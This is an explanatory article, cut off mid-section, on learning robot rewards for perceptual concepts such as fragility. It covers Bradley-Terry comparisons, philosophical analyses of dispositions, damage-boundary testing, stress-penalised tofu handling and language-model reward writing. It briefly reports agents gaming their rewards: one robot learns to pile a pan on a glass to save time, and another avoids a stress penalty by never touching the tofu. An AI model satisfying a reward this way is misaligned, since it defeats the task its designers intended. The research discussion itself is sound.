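# Learning rewards from perceptual concepts such as fragility

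## What is a reward function, and what is a perceptual concept?

A reward function is a rule that gives each situation or behaviour a number, with higher numbers for better situations or behaviours. Engineers write such rules to tell a learning machine, such as a household robot, what to aim for. Some goals are easy to express this way. For example, the distance between a mug and the edge of a shelf can be calculated by subtraction. Goals that involve properties like fragility or gentleness are harder, because almost anyone can see that a wine glass is fragile or that a grip is gentle, but almost nobody could write down how they can tell. Researchers in robotics and machine learning have therefore looked for ways to let a machine learn such properties from examples and then use what it has learned as part of the reward.

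Suppose a robot has to move a drinking glass, a plastic cup and a metal pan from a table to the sink. The owner also wants the glass to stay unbroken.

### Learning from reward

The robot could learn this job by reinforcement learning, which trains an agent (here the robot and its software) by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe the process as a loop. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, such as where the gripper and the glass are, and takes an action, such as closing the gripper. The surroundings then change, partly by chance, since a wet glass may slip. The agent receives a single number, the reward, and the loop starts again. The agent chooses actions by a rule called its policy, which can be as simple as a lookup table or far more complicated.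 In a given state, a policy may always pick the same action or choose among several with set probabilities. Training changes the policy but not the reward function.

What the agent tries to maximise is the total over the whole job, usually with later rewards counting for less:

total = r0 + γ·r1 + γ²·r2 + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot gets one point for each item that reaches the sink, and γ is 0.9. An item that arrives at step 10 then adds about 0.35 to the total, and one that arrives at step 20 adds about 0.12. Discounting therefore favors speed, even though the reward has no explicit term for it. If a gentle grasp takes ten extra steps, the item adds about two thirds less to the total.

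In this loop, the reward is the robot's only information about what its owner wants. If the robot smashes the glass on its first attempt, it will learn to avoid doing so again only if the smash lowered the reward.

### A reward as a weighted sum

Designers have traditionally built rewards out of features. A feature is a function that turns a situation into one number for one aspect of it, and the reward adds the features up, each with a weight:

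r(s) = w1·f1(s) + w2·f2(s)

Here, s is the situation. For the table, f1 is the number of items in the sink and f2 is the number of minutes the robot has taken, with weights w1 = 2 and w2 = −1. We score each clearing once, when it ends.

The robot can do the job in two ways. The careful way is to put the pan in the sink, then the cup, and then the glass by itself, which takes two minutes. The quick way is to drop the glass in first, toss the cup in after it and put the pan on top of the glass, which takes one minute. The careful way scores 2·3 − 1·2 = 4 and the quick way scores 2·3 − 1·1 = 5, so the robot learns the quick way, with the pan on top of the glass.

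The reward lacks a feature for fragility. Suppose we add a feature f3 that measures the strain on fragile items from 0 to 1. With a weight of −4, it reverses the order.

| | Items in sink | Minutes | Strain on fragile items | Score without strain | Score with strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful clearing | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Quick clearing | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 5 | 1.4 |

The designer could not have got the same result by tuning the first two weights. Both clearings put three items in the sink, so w1 adds the same amount to each, and only the minutes separate their scores. If w2 is negative, the quick clearing scores higher, and if w2 is zero, they tie. If w2 is positive, the careful clearing scores higher than the quick one, but a robot that dawdles for five minutes and then puts the pan on the glass scores higher than both. Replacing the weighted sum with a more complex formula doesn't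 help either. A careful clearing and a rough one that both take two minutes have the same f1 and the same f2, so any function of those two numbers must give them the same score. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that the choice of features limits which rewards a robot can learn, whether a weighted sum or a neural network combines them.

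Designers used to pick the features by hand before the robot started work, often through slow trial and error. Bobu and colleagues argue that a complete list is impossible for most real tasks. In the table example, the designer adds fragility, then remembers that the pan may still be hot, or that the cup has tea in it. A missing feature causes problems even when a person is there to help. If the owner grabs the robot's arm and steers the pan away from the glass, a robot that has only f1 and f2 can interpret this only as information about items and minutes.

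### What the reward function has to read

Adding f3 to the formula took one line. Computing it is another matter, and depends on what input the reward function gets.

A reward function can take state variables as input. These are named quantities that a program can read, such as the position of the cup or the opening of the gripper in millimetres. A reward function written as code or logic over such quantities is called a programmatic reward. For example, it might add one point if the cup's position lies inside the sink. Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, use short rules of this type as reference definitions for spatial properties. They compute "near" from the distance between two objects, with a cut-off at 0.3 metres, and "upright" from the angle between an object's axis and the vertical, with a cut-off at 45 degrees.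 They then map both results onto a scale from 0 to 1.

A simulator can readily supply state variables, such as the positions of objects, because it has to keep track of every object anyway. A robot in a kitchen has to estimate those positions from its sensors. Bobu and colleagues note that even modern software struggles to do this when one object partly hides another or when the object is new to it. State variables that the simulator supplies during training, but that the robot doesn't have in use, are called privileged information.

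The robot in the kitchen does have raw sensor data. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels, with three values per pixel, consists of 921,600 numbers, each giving the brightness of red, green or blue at one spot. No single number indicates "fragile", or even "glass". If someone moves the glass from a dark wooden table onto a white cloth, most of the pixels inside its outline change because the camera sees the background through it, but the glass is exactly as fragile as before. It is easy to write a line of code that subtracts four points whenever a certain pixel is brighter than 180, but it would be useless because that pixel's brightness doesn't show whether an object is fragile.

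Adding more state variables does not easily solve this problem. *Perceptual Reward Functions* (Edwards, Isbell and Takanishi, 2016) gives the example of a robot that folds origami. Its programmer would have to define what counts as correct for every figure, and it is not clear what the state variables should be. A person, however, can look at a picture of the finished figure and tell whether the folded paper matches. Fragility poses a similar difficulty. A simulator may store the shape and pose of the glass, but it has no entry for "fragile" unless someone added one, and fragility is hard to derive from the other entries.

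A perceptual concept here means a property that people judge by looking, listening or touching, without a definition they could state. Bobu and colleagues use the word "concept" more broadly, for a function φ that takes a situation and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly a property is present. A programmer can write φ by hand for "near". For fragility, φ might return 0.9 for the glass, 0.2 for the cup and 0 for the pan, but those values have to come from people's judgement because there is no rule to compute them from.

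Once φ exists, ordinary code can compute the rest. For the strain feature f3, the code could multiply each item's fragility by the load on it and take the largest result. With a full load of 1 on the glass, this gives the 0.9 in the table.

### Getting a reward out of people

Reward learning means inferring a reward function from human input instead of writing it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the input is a set of demonstrations. The owner clears the table a few times, and an algorithm searches for a reward function that the demonstrated behaviour would maximise. The robot can then train on that reward and may learn to handle tables that the owner never cleared. But many reward functions fit the same demonstrations. Gammelli and colleagues give the extreme case, in which every weight is zero, so all behaviours score the same and the demonstrated one is trivially among the best. More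 plausible alternatives cause more problems in practice. When a person carries a cup around a laptop, the obvious explanation is that the cup should stay away from the laptop, but Bobu and colleagues point out that a single demonstration also fits other explanations, such as that the person likes curved paths.

Asking people for numbers directly doesn't work well, because they are unreliable at putting exact figures on what they prefer. It is much easier to say which of two things would break first. Such a judgement, that one of two items has more of a property or is better, is a pairwise comparison. The usual way to turn comparisons into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who presented it in 1952. It gives every item a hidden score u and assumes that

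P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Equal scores give 50%. A difference of 1 gives about 73%, a difference of 2 about 88% and a difference of 3 about 95%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from an equivalent version that is perhaps easier to picture. Each item has a positive strength p, and A wins with probability pA / (pA + pB). Setting p = exp(u) turns one version into the other, so a lead of 1 in score means 2.7 times the strength, and A wins 2.7 times out of 3.7.

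In practice, we know the choices but not the scores, so an algorithm looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. If 88 out of 100 people call the glass more fragile than the plastic cup, a score gap of 2 fits. If 73 out of 100 call the cup more fragile than the pan, a gap of 1 fits. The gap between the glass and the pan is then 3, so the model predicts that about 95 out of 100 people would call the glass more fragile than the pan, even though nobody was asked to compare those two.

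The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so the glass's score can be used only to compare it with the other items, not to determine whether it is fragile. This is one reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a reward trained on comparisons as a proxy rather than an absolute measure. The size of a gap between scores reflects how reliably people agree. If all 100 people pick the glass over the pan and there are no other data, the best-fitting gap has no upper limit, but that doesn't make the glass infinitely more fragile. The model also cannot represent circular preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of single scores fits their choices. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this restriction as a motive for replacing the model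 with a game-theoretic one.

The items A and B can also be short stretches of behaviour, as in *RENEW* (2026). A person says which is better or calls a tie, and the fitted score serves as the reward. The owner of the robot could watch recordings of the two clearings and choose. With the full reward from the table, the careful clearing scores 4 and the other scores 1.4, so the model predicts about a 93% chance that the owner picks the careful one. Without the strain feature, the scores are 4 and 5, and the predicted chance falls to 27%. If the owner keeps picking the careful clearing anyway, that is decent evidence that the reward lacks something.

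### Features that nobody wrote

A neural network can replace the missing code that turns an image into a score. It is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, arranged in layers. The first layer computes simple combinations of the pixel values, each further layer combines the results of the one before, and the last outputs a single number, which can serve as the score u. The adjustable values start out random, so the score is meaningless at first. The network is then trained on examples, such as a photograph of the glass and one of the pan, together with a person's judgment that the glass is more fragile. The algorithm computes the Bradley-Terry probability of that judgment and a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.69 if the network's scores imply 50% and about 0.13 if they imply 88%. Calculus gives the direction in which a small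 change to each adjustable value would lower the penalty, and gradient descent repeatedly changes all the values slightly in those directions. The middle layers come to compute quantities that help predict the judgments, perhaps a response to thin rims or to bright highlights. These are features like f1 and f2, except that nobody chose them and often nobody can name them. Bobu and colleagues train a network with essentially this penalty, on ordered pairs of situations drawn from "feature traces", which are movements during which a person makes one property steadily decrease.

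A network can go further and learn the whole reward from demonstrations and raw data, with no list of features. The designer then can't forget a feature, but the problem of rival explanations gets much worse, because a flexible function of so many inputs can fit the same few demonstrations in a vast number of ways. Ruling out the wrong ones takes a lot of varied human input. Bobu and colleagues report that methods that learned directly from three-dimensional sensor data needed thousands of labelled examples even for a single spatial relation between two objects, which is more than anyone is likely to provide for a task like clearing a table.

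## Why is fragility hard to define in code?

The strain feature in the table-clearing reward needs a fragility value for each item, and those values came from people's judgement. A programmer would rather write a function, fragile(object), that computes them.

### Looking up the material

The simplest version checks what the object is made of:

```
def fragile(object):
    return object.material in {"glass", "ceramic"}
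```

This gives the right answer for the glass, the cup and the pan, but the wrong one for a toughened glass shelf, which survives knocks that would shatter a wine glass. It also misses eggs and electronics. Adding "calcium carbonate" to the list would catch the eggshell, but it would also label a marble worktop fragile. A hard drive's case may be aluminium, like the pan, so adding "aluminium" could catch the drive but would mislabel the pan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) mentions a fragile house of cards, in which no single card is fragile.

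Even a perfect list of materials would not be enough to define fragility. David Lewis points out in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that glass-blowers anneal a new joint, heating it and letting it cool slowly, to make it less fragile. The joint is the same glass in the same shape before and after. When a fragile object is struck and breaks, some property of the object combines with the blow to cause the break. Lewis calls this property the "causal basis" of the object's fragility, and he notes that different fragile things may have different causal bases. A lookup table has to list each basis separately, and a new object may have one that isn't listed.

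### Asking what would happen

The egg, the hard drive and the house of cards are alike in how they would react to a knock. Philosophers call this kind of property a disposition. An object can have a disposition without ever showing it, so a glass that spends fifty years in a cupboard is fragile the whole time.

The traditional definition is the simple conditional analysis: an object is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed versions of it. With a good enough simulator, it is easy to program:

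```
def fragile(object):
    world = copy(current_world)
    strike(world, object)
    return broken(world, object)
```

Most philosophers who have written about the analysis since the 1990s think it is wrong in both directions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, C. B. Martin published the first type of counterexample in 1994. He imagined a dead electrical wire attached to a device, the "electro-fink", that makes the wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct if touched, yet it is dead. Run in reverse, the device makes a live wire go dead at the moment of contact. Lewis tells a similar story about a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass. If anything hits it, he will instantly cast a spell that makes it sturdy. The glass is fragile now, but it would not break if struck. Such cases are called finks. Lewis gives a real example, a fast circuit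 breaker, which does much the same to a live wire.

Mark Johnston (1992) and Alexander Bird (1998) found a more ordinary counterexample, known as a mask. If the drinking glass is packed in foam, it will survive a blow. Unlike the sorcerer, the foam doesn't change the glass, so the glass is still fragile, but the function above returns False. If the robot stores this answer and then unpacks the glass, it will handle the glass as carelessly as it handles the pan.

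A mimic is the opposite case, where something sturdy would break if struck. In Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam hears it, comes over and tears the dish apart. In a kitchen, a knock might send the plastic cup into a running waste disposal unit. The simulation would end with a broken cup, so the function would return True even though the cup wasn't fragile.

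Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis by arguing that the packed glass isn't disposed to break when struck. In their view, it has a different disposition, which is to break when struck without its packing. This position has some merit for a robot, since a packed glass needs less care. But someone who writes "fragile" on a well-packed box is describing the glass inside, and expects the word to stay true when the box is opened.

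The main question is whether fragility depends only on the object or also on its surroundings. Lewis argues that it depends only on the object. If two glasses from the same production line are physically identical, it seems wrong to say that one stops being fragile because a sorcerer plans to protect it.

### Lewis's repair

Lewis revised the definition to refer to the causal basis. In slightly simplified form, an object is fragile if it has some internal property B such that, if something struck it and it kept B for long enough, the blow and B together would cause it to break. By this definition, the sorcerer's glass is still fragile. It would break if it kept its molecular structure during the blow, and the spell prevents this only by removing that structure.

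A simulator that implements this has to hold B fixed while it strikes the object, so the programmer has to know which property B is. Freezing everything about the glass doesn't work, as Lewis shows. A glass whose internal state cannot change can't bend, compress or vibrate, so it can't break either. Specifying the right property for every type of object again requires a lookup table.

The repair also doesn't handle glass packed in foam, which keeps its molecular structure throughout the blow and still survives. Lewis answers that such cases should be handled by spelling out the particular concept. A poison, for example, is something that kills if taken *without its antidote*, and fragile things break by a certain "direct and standard process" that doesn't include being broken by an angry man. This may satisfy a philosopher who wants to know what dispositions are in general, but it is less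 helpful to a programmer, who has to write down every exception.

The programmer could add a catch-all clause, such as "if struck under standard conditions", but it is hard to say what counts as standard without making the definition empty. Several philosophers have complained that such clauses end up meaning that the object would break if struck, unless it didn't. Mellor (2000), in *The Semantics and Ontology of Dispositions*, proposes "if x were stressed without ceasing to be fragile it would break", which uses the word "fragile" to define fragility. He argues that people can still learn from it what to call fragile, and he is probably right, but a function written this way would call itself forever.

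### How hard a blow?

Even if we exclude cases involving foam, sorcerers and waste disposal units, the function still calls strike(world, object), and someone has to decide how hard to strike. The test gives the wrong answer if the strike is hard enough to break a plastic cup, as with a sledgehammer, or too light to break a glass, as with a feather. Mellor suggests that fragile things break when "relatively suddenly and lightly stressed", and admits that "relatively" depends on our interests and on the kind of object.

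Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, argue that specifying exact test conditions doesn't work either. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, quotes one of their examples: a drop on Earth from exactly one metre, through a substance as dense as air, onto a surface of a specified hardness. A very sturdy concrete block might have one weak spot, so that landing on a particular corner at just the right angle and with just the right force sets off a chain reaction that breaks it. If the test is that drop, the block counts as fragile. A crystal glass might survive a drop at one particular angle, and a test at that angle would classify it as sturdy.

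Any single test also gives only a yes-or-no answer. If the glass and the cup both pass or both fail, the test can't show that the glass is more fragile.

Manley and Wasserman instead propose that an object is fragile if it would break in a suitable proportion of the possible ways of dropping it, and more fragile than another object if it would break in a greater proportion of them. The concrete block breaks in only one of a great many cases, so it isn't fragile. *Proportional dispositional predicates* (Gasparri, 2021) draws a related distinction between "breakable" and "fragile", in which one relevant possible break is enough to make an object breakable but not fragile.

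This looks much more usable in code. A program could simulate 100 drops of an object and score it by the share that end in a break, but the score would depend on which drops were chosen. The glass might break in 80 of them, the cup in 10 and the pan in none. If half the drops had been onto carpet, the glass might have scored 50%. If they had all been from a third-floor window, the cup might have scored 70%. There are infinitely many possible drops, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has a clear, non-arbitrary way to say what proportion of an infinite set something is. Manley and Wasserman let the context determine what proportion is suitable, but a program has no context unless someone supplies it, as a list of drops with a weight for each.

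The right list also depends on what the object is for. Mellor gives the example of a prefabricated bridge that would break if dropped on the way to its site but not under ordinary traffic. He concludes that we should distinguish fragility under dropping from fragility under vibration, much as we distinguish solubility in water from solubility in oil.

### How packaging engineers do it

As Mellor recommends, packaging engineers defined fragility for one type of stress, the shock of a drop or a knock in transit. Their method is called the damage boundary, and *Product Fragility Analysis Made Easy* (2017), a white paper from the test laboratory Westpak, dates it to the late 1960s. This definition is the strongest candidate for a counterexample to the claim that fragility can't be written in code.

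The method describes a shock by two numbers. One is the velocity change, which is how much the product's speed changes during the impact. The other is the peak acceleration, which is how abruptly it changes. Each product has a critical value for both, and it suffers damage only if the shock exceeds the two of them together:

```
def damaged(shock, item):
    return (shock.velocity_change > item.critical_velocity_change
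            and shock.acceleration > item.critical_acceleration)
```

The two thresholds follow from a simple physical model. *Shock Response Spectrum and Fatigue Damage* (Daum, 1999) explains that engineers treat the fragile part of a product as a weight on a frictionless spring inside a rigid frame. Suppose the part vibrates naturally at ω radians per second and fails when its own acceleration reaches a. A very short shock changes the frame's speed by ΔV before the part has had time to move. The part then swings with a peak acceleration of ω·ΔV, so it fails only if ΔV exceeds a/ω. A long, steady shock of strength A swings the part to a peak of 2A, so it fails only if A exceeds a/2.

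In this invented example, the drinking glass has a critical velocity change of 1.5 m/s and a critical acceleration of 50 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of free fall. An object that falls from height h lands at a speed of √(2·9.81·h), which is about 1.0 m/s for 5 cm and 2.4 m/s for 30 cm. If it doesn't bounce, that speed is also its velocity change. If it slows down evenly, its acceleration in g is the drop height divided by the stopping distance.

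| Drop | Stopping distance | Velocity change | Acceleration | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm onto a hard counter | 0.5 mm | 1.0 m/s | 100 g | Survives |
| 30 cm onto a hard counter | 1 mm | 2.4 m/s | 300 g | Breaks |
| 30 cm onto a folded towel | 10 mm | 2.4 m/s | 30 g | Survives |

The 5 cm drop ends abruptly, but the glass is moving too slowly to break. The towel spreads the stop over a longer distance, though the landing speed is the same. A bounce would make the glass more likely to break, because the upward speed adds to the velocity change. If the glass rebounded from the 5 cm drop at 0.6 m/s, the total change would be 1.6 m/s and it would break.

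This definition deals with several of the philosophers' problems. Foam no longer makes a glass less fragile, because it lowers the acceleration that reaches the glass without changing the glass's thresholds. The thresholds also give degrees of fragility, but because there are two of them, products can't always be ranked from most to least fragile. For example, a second glass with thresholds of 1.0 m/s and 80 g would break if it fell 8 cm onto a hard counter, hitting it at about 1.25 m/s, while the first glass would survive. But if both fell 30 cm onto a thin cloth that stopped them at 60 g, the first would break and the second would survive.

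Engineers find these thresholds by shocking a product until it is damaged. The standards body ASTM International sets out the procedure in *Standard Test Methods for Mechanical-Shock Fragility of Products, Using Shock Machines* (1999). A technician fastens the product to a platform and gives it a shock that lasts at most 3 milliseconds and should be too weak to harm it. If the product survives, the technician raises the velocity change, typically by 0.13 m/s, and repeats the test until it fails. The critical velocity change is the midpoint between the last shock the product survived and the one that damaged it. A second series of longer shocks finds the critical acceleration in the same way, in steps of about 5 g. These shocks must have a velocity change at least 1.57 times the critical velocity change. This factor is π/2 and follows from the spring model, in which a steady shock has its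 full effect only if it lasts for at least half of the part's natural vibration period.

The results apply to one product in one direction. Most products have different thresholds in different orientations, and the points where the fixture supports the product also strongly affect the outcome. The results are also fairly noisy. When a laboratory repeated the velocity test on three types of packaged item, the standard deviations were 0.17, 0.37 and 0.55 m/s. An error of 0.5 m/s would be a third of the threshold we gave the drinking glass. ASTM does not state whether the method is biased, because there is no accepted way to establish a true value for comparison.

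A manufacturer shipping ten thousand identical televisions can reasonably smash a few to learn how much foam to use. A household robot that encounters an unfamiliar glass has no spares to test. It could also break the glass without a shock. When the robot clears the table quickly, the pan may come to rest gently on the glass, with hardly any velocity change, and still crush it.

### Reading stress from a simulator

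In simulation, a robot can break things without doing real damage, and the program can read forces that no household robot could measure. In *Sim-to-Real Gentle Manipulation of Deformable and Fragile Objects with Stress-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Ikemura, Dong and colleagues (2025) used these advantages to train a robot arm to handle tofu. Their simulator models a block of tofu as a cloud of particles and computes the stress on each one (the internal force per unit area, in pascals), so they could write the penalty for rough handling as an ordinary formula.

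They still had to choose how to turn thousands of stresses into one number. Damage depends mainly on the highest stress anywhere in the block, but that value jumps around a lot from one simulated run to the next. The average is steadier but can hide damage. A firm grasp across the whole block and a pinch at one corner had nearly the same average stress, although the pinch was much more likely to tear the tofu. Ikemura and colleagues therefore combined the average σ_mean with σ_top10, the median of the highest tenth of the stresses:

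penalty = −(1/β)·(α·σ_top10 + (1 − α)·σ_mean)²

The penalty formula uses an α of 0.8 and a β of 6,000, and its result is multiplied by 0.00005 before being added to the reward. For a grasp with a σ_top10 of 10,000 Pa and an average of 2,000 Pa, the bracketed term is 8,400 and the final penalty is about 0.59, compared with 2 points for reaching the goal. Because the bracketed term is squared, halving every stress cuts the penalty to a quarter.

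The robot needs none of these numbers when it is in use. Its policy uses a depth camera's view of the tofu's shape and the position and opening of the gripper. Stress is privileged information, available only during training. The simulated tofu also varied in stiffness and friction from run to run, so that the policy wouldn't depend on one exact set of properties.

The two tasks were lifting a piece of tofu at least 9 cm and pushing one to a target circle. The results for lifting a cylinder in simulation show the penalty's effect.

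| Training | Success | Highest stress (Pa) |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 90% | 32,879 |
| Task reward and stress penalty | 0% | no successful lifts |
| Task reward and demonstrations | 95% | 23,888 |
| Task reward, stress penalty and demonstrations | 97% | 17,774 |
| All of these, after practice on a rigid block | 98% | 16,915 |

With only the task reward and the penalty, the robot learned to avoid the penalty by not touching the tofu. It needed 20 human demonstrations, or practice on a rigid block of the same shape, to learn to accept some stress on the tofu in order to lift it. The demonstrations weren't enough without the penalty either, even though the demonstrators had tried to be gentle.

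Ikemura and colleagues report that their method lowered stress by 36.5% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. We get the same figure if we take the better of their two versions on each of the four simulated tests (lifting and pushing, each with a cylinder and a cube) and average the reductions in the highest stress. The version with the penalty and demonstrations averages about 36% across the four tests, while the version that adds the rigid practice averages only about 23%. These averages cover only successful attempts, and an attempt counted as a success even if it damaged the tofu. On the cube-pushing test, the version with the penalty and demonstrations succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 76% for ordinary training.

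The real-world evidence is encouraging but small. The robot lifted a wet foam block ten times with each policy, and the researchers weighed the water it squeezed out. The block lost 42% of its water under the policy from ordinary training and 10% under the policy trained with the penalty and demonstrations. Both policies succeeded in all ten lifts. For real tofu, the researchers judged the damage by eye, and they didn't repeat the trials because they wanted to avoid wasting food.

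So the penalty works when every object is tofu, but the formula doesn't account for how much stress an object can take. On the dining table, it would penalise a given stress in the metal pan as much as the same stress in the glass. To fix this, the program would have to divide each stress by the object's strength, which is effectively the missing fragility value.

### Three separate obstacles

"Fragility is hard to define" covers at least three difficulties, and they need different remedies.

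The most philosophical reason is that fragility has no agreed definition. Other concepts may be even harder to define. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that no set of conditions covers everything we call a game, and that games are linked only by overlapping "family resemblances". In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people treat many everyday categories as a matter of degree, so that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Mellor thinks "fragile" is easier to define than "game", because one broad condition about breaking under stress covers all its uses, but he concedes that we learn almost nothing from this condition about when we apply the word. People with a shared purpose can still agree on a narrower definition, as the packaging engineers did.

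Even with a good definition of fragility, a programmer may not have the values it requires. The owner's wine glass has a definite critical acceleration, but a camera can't measure it, and testing for it destroys the glass. A language model that writes reward programs could easily produce the damage-boundary function above, but it would still need the thresholds. A simulator can supply them during training if someone has already specified what the objects are made of and how strong they are. Another option is to have people label which objects look fragile, although a label records what someone expects to happen to the glass rather than what would actually happen.

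Finally, the boundary between damaged and undamaged depends on the person and the purpose, so better physics or sensors can't settle where it should lie. ASTM counts a product as damaged if it stops working, but also if its appearance is "unacceptably altered", and somebody has to decide what is unacceptable. One owner throws away a glass with a chipped rim, while another keeps drinking from it. If a robot works for both, the same knock counts as damage in only one of their kitchens.

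## How much can a reward program express?

A reward program can describe careful behaviour quite well even without a definition of fragility. It can test conditions, count events and require them in a certain order, so it can express far more than the weighted sum in the table-clearing example. Goals that people invented for fun, without thinking about code, are a good test of how much such programs can express.

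### Ninety-eight games as programs

In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) gave participants a simulation of a child's bedroom containing balls, blocks and furniture, and asked each to invent a single-player game with a scoring system. The researchers then translated 98 of the games by hand into a formal language adapted from an older one for planning problems.

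The language combines predicates with temporal operators. A predicate is a yes-or-no test on objects, such as whether the player is holding a ball. A temporal operator says when the test has to come out true. In slightly simplified notation, this is a rule for throwing a ball into a bin:

```
throw_in_bin(ball b, bin h):
    then(
        once(standing_on(player, rug) and holds(player, b)),
        hold(moving(b) and not holds(player, b)),
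        once(inside(b, h) and not moving(b)))
```

Here, b stands for some ball and h for some bin. The operator "once" means its condition must be true at a single moment, "hold" means it must stay true until the next condition is met, and "then" orders the three conditions. So the player must stand on the rug with the ball in hand, the ball must then keep moving without the player touching it, and it must come to rest in the bin. A player who walks over to the bin and drops the ball in doesn't satisfy the rule, because they weren't on the rug when they let go of the ball.

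A game also needs a scoring rule. The simplest, count(throw_in_bin), gives one point per successful throw. Other rules count each object only once, or record a number at a chosen moment and use it in the score. A game can also specify how to set up the room and when play ends.

A small vocabulary can express many different rules. Davidson and colleagues found 126 different combinations of operators and predicates in the games, ignoring which objects they mentioned. The five most common made up 47.5% of all uses, while half of the 126 appeared only once. One rule with rare combinations requires the player to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk. This is fairly close to what the owner of the drinking glass wants.

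To check the translations, the researchers ran the programs on recordings of participants playing in the room. The 98 programs had 249 parts, and at least one recording met the condition for 226 of those parts. Of the 98 inventors, 86 satisfied some part of their own translated game and 56 satisfied all of it. This is decent evidence that most of the programs describe something people can do, but weaker evidence that each program matches what its inventor meant, since a failure could come from a bad translation or a bad throw.

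### What the translation lost

Davidson and colleagues excluded six games because they were unclear or incomplete, and two because they were too complex. One of those two referred to the experiment's own controls, and the other described several games at once. They also excluded games that needed too much subjectivity or interpretation, which would presumably have ruled out a game like "arrange the toys so that the room looks cosy".

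These exclusions are few, but the experiment required a scoring system, which had already steered people away from such goals. Participants who had to explain how to win points were more likely to think of getting balls into bins than of making something cosy. So the 98 games show that programs can express many goals that people already know how to score. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program, and suggest that such a goal might correspond to a range of programs with different probabilities.

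Twelve of the 249 parts used rare conditions that the researchers could write down but their software could not evaluate. Where they had to simplify, they chose to risk missing an event that happened rather than counting one that didn't.

The predicate for holding an object appears 327 times in the games, and the one for being in motion appears 312 times. "Broken" appears twice, and there is no predicate for "fragile". The program can therefore penalise a break after it happens, if the simulator records it, but cannot identify beforehand which object needs care.

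### Reward machines

To score a recording, Davidson and colleagues' software turns each program into a reward machine, a device that Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018. A reward machine is a short list of states with rules for moving between them, and each move can pay a reward. This one describes the careful way of clearing the table:

| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
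|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Pan enters the sink | Pan done | 1 |
| Pan done | Cup enters the sink | Cup done | 1 |
| Cup done | Glass enters the sink | Finished | 1 |
| Any | Glass breaks | Failed | −4 |

The careful clearing earns 3 points. In the quick clearing, the glass goes into the sink first and the cup second, but the start state has no rule for either event, so neither earns points. The pan then earns 1 point, and if it crushes the glass, the total drops to −3.

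A reward machine's current state works as a memory. A photograph of a full sink may not show what went in first, and a reward that depends only on the latest photograph can't take the order into account. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reward models for robots, gives a similar example. When a robot has to move several objects, picking up the first can look nearly identical to picking up the second, even though the robot has made more progress by then. The policy can take the machine's current state as an extra input when it chooses actions. The machine also gives a reward for each subgoal, so the robot doesn't have to finish the whole job by luck before it gets any feedback.

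This machine produces careful behaviour without any reference to fragility, but only because its author knew the glass was fragile and put it last. If the table held a china bowl and a steel ladle instead, somebody would have to write a new machine.

### Language models as reward programmers

Once goals are programs, software can generate them. Davidson and colleagues built a system that repeatedly altered and recombined programs, keeping those that scored as most human-like on features of their code. Raters then judged the games' human-likeness on a five-point scale. Generated games of the types that participants had also invented scored 2.67, compared with 2.81 for the participants' own games, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Generated games of other types scored 2.12. The formal language permits pointless and even impossible games, and the results got much worse when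 the researchers removed the features that checked whether anyone in the recordings had ever met a given condition.

In 2023, several groups showed that language models could write rewards for robots. Zhang and colleagues describe Text2Reward and Language to Rewards as converting a written description of a task into a reward function that a computer can run. The owner might type "clear the table quickly" and get code that adds points for each item in the sink and subtracts points for each minute taken.

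Eureka, which Jason Ma and colleagues presented in the same year, adds a loop in which the language model revises its rewards. The model receives the task description and the simulator's source code, which shows the available variables. It writes several candidate rewards, and the system trains a policy on each. The model then gets a report on how the best policy performed and how each term of its reward changed during training, and it writes improved candidates for the next round. Ma and colleagues reported that Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average improvement of 52%.

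Chen, Moorman and Gombolay (2025), in *ELEMENTAL*, got less impressive results when they ran Eureka with the language model GPT-4o on nine simulated tasks. Eureka beat the hand-written reward on only one task, flying a quadcopter, though it came close on two others. On a task with a robotic hand, it failed to write runnable code in six attempts. They also used a stricter measure, averaging success over the last 100 steps of training, while Eureka's original evaluation used the best value reached at any point.

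Chen and colleagues also suspected that GPT-4o had memorised some of the published rewards. In a task where a simulated four-legged "ant" has to run forward, they reversed the order of the variables that describe its state. The physics stayed the same, but the score of Eureka's policy fell from 6.88 to 5.96. When the ant had to run backward, the score was 5.62. These results fit their suspicion but could be due to chance, since they come from a single task and the best of three runs in each condition.

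### Fitting the weights to demonstrations

Writing the terms of a reward and deciding how much each should count are different skills. In ELEMENTAL, the system that Chen and colleagues propose, a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text together) writes the terms, and inverse reinforcement learning determines how much each one counts.

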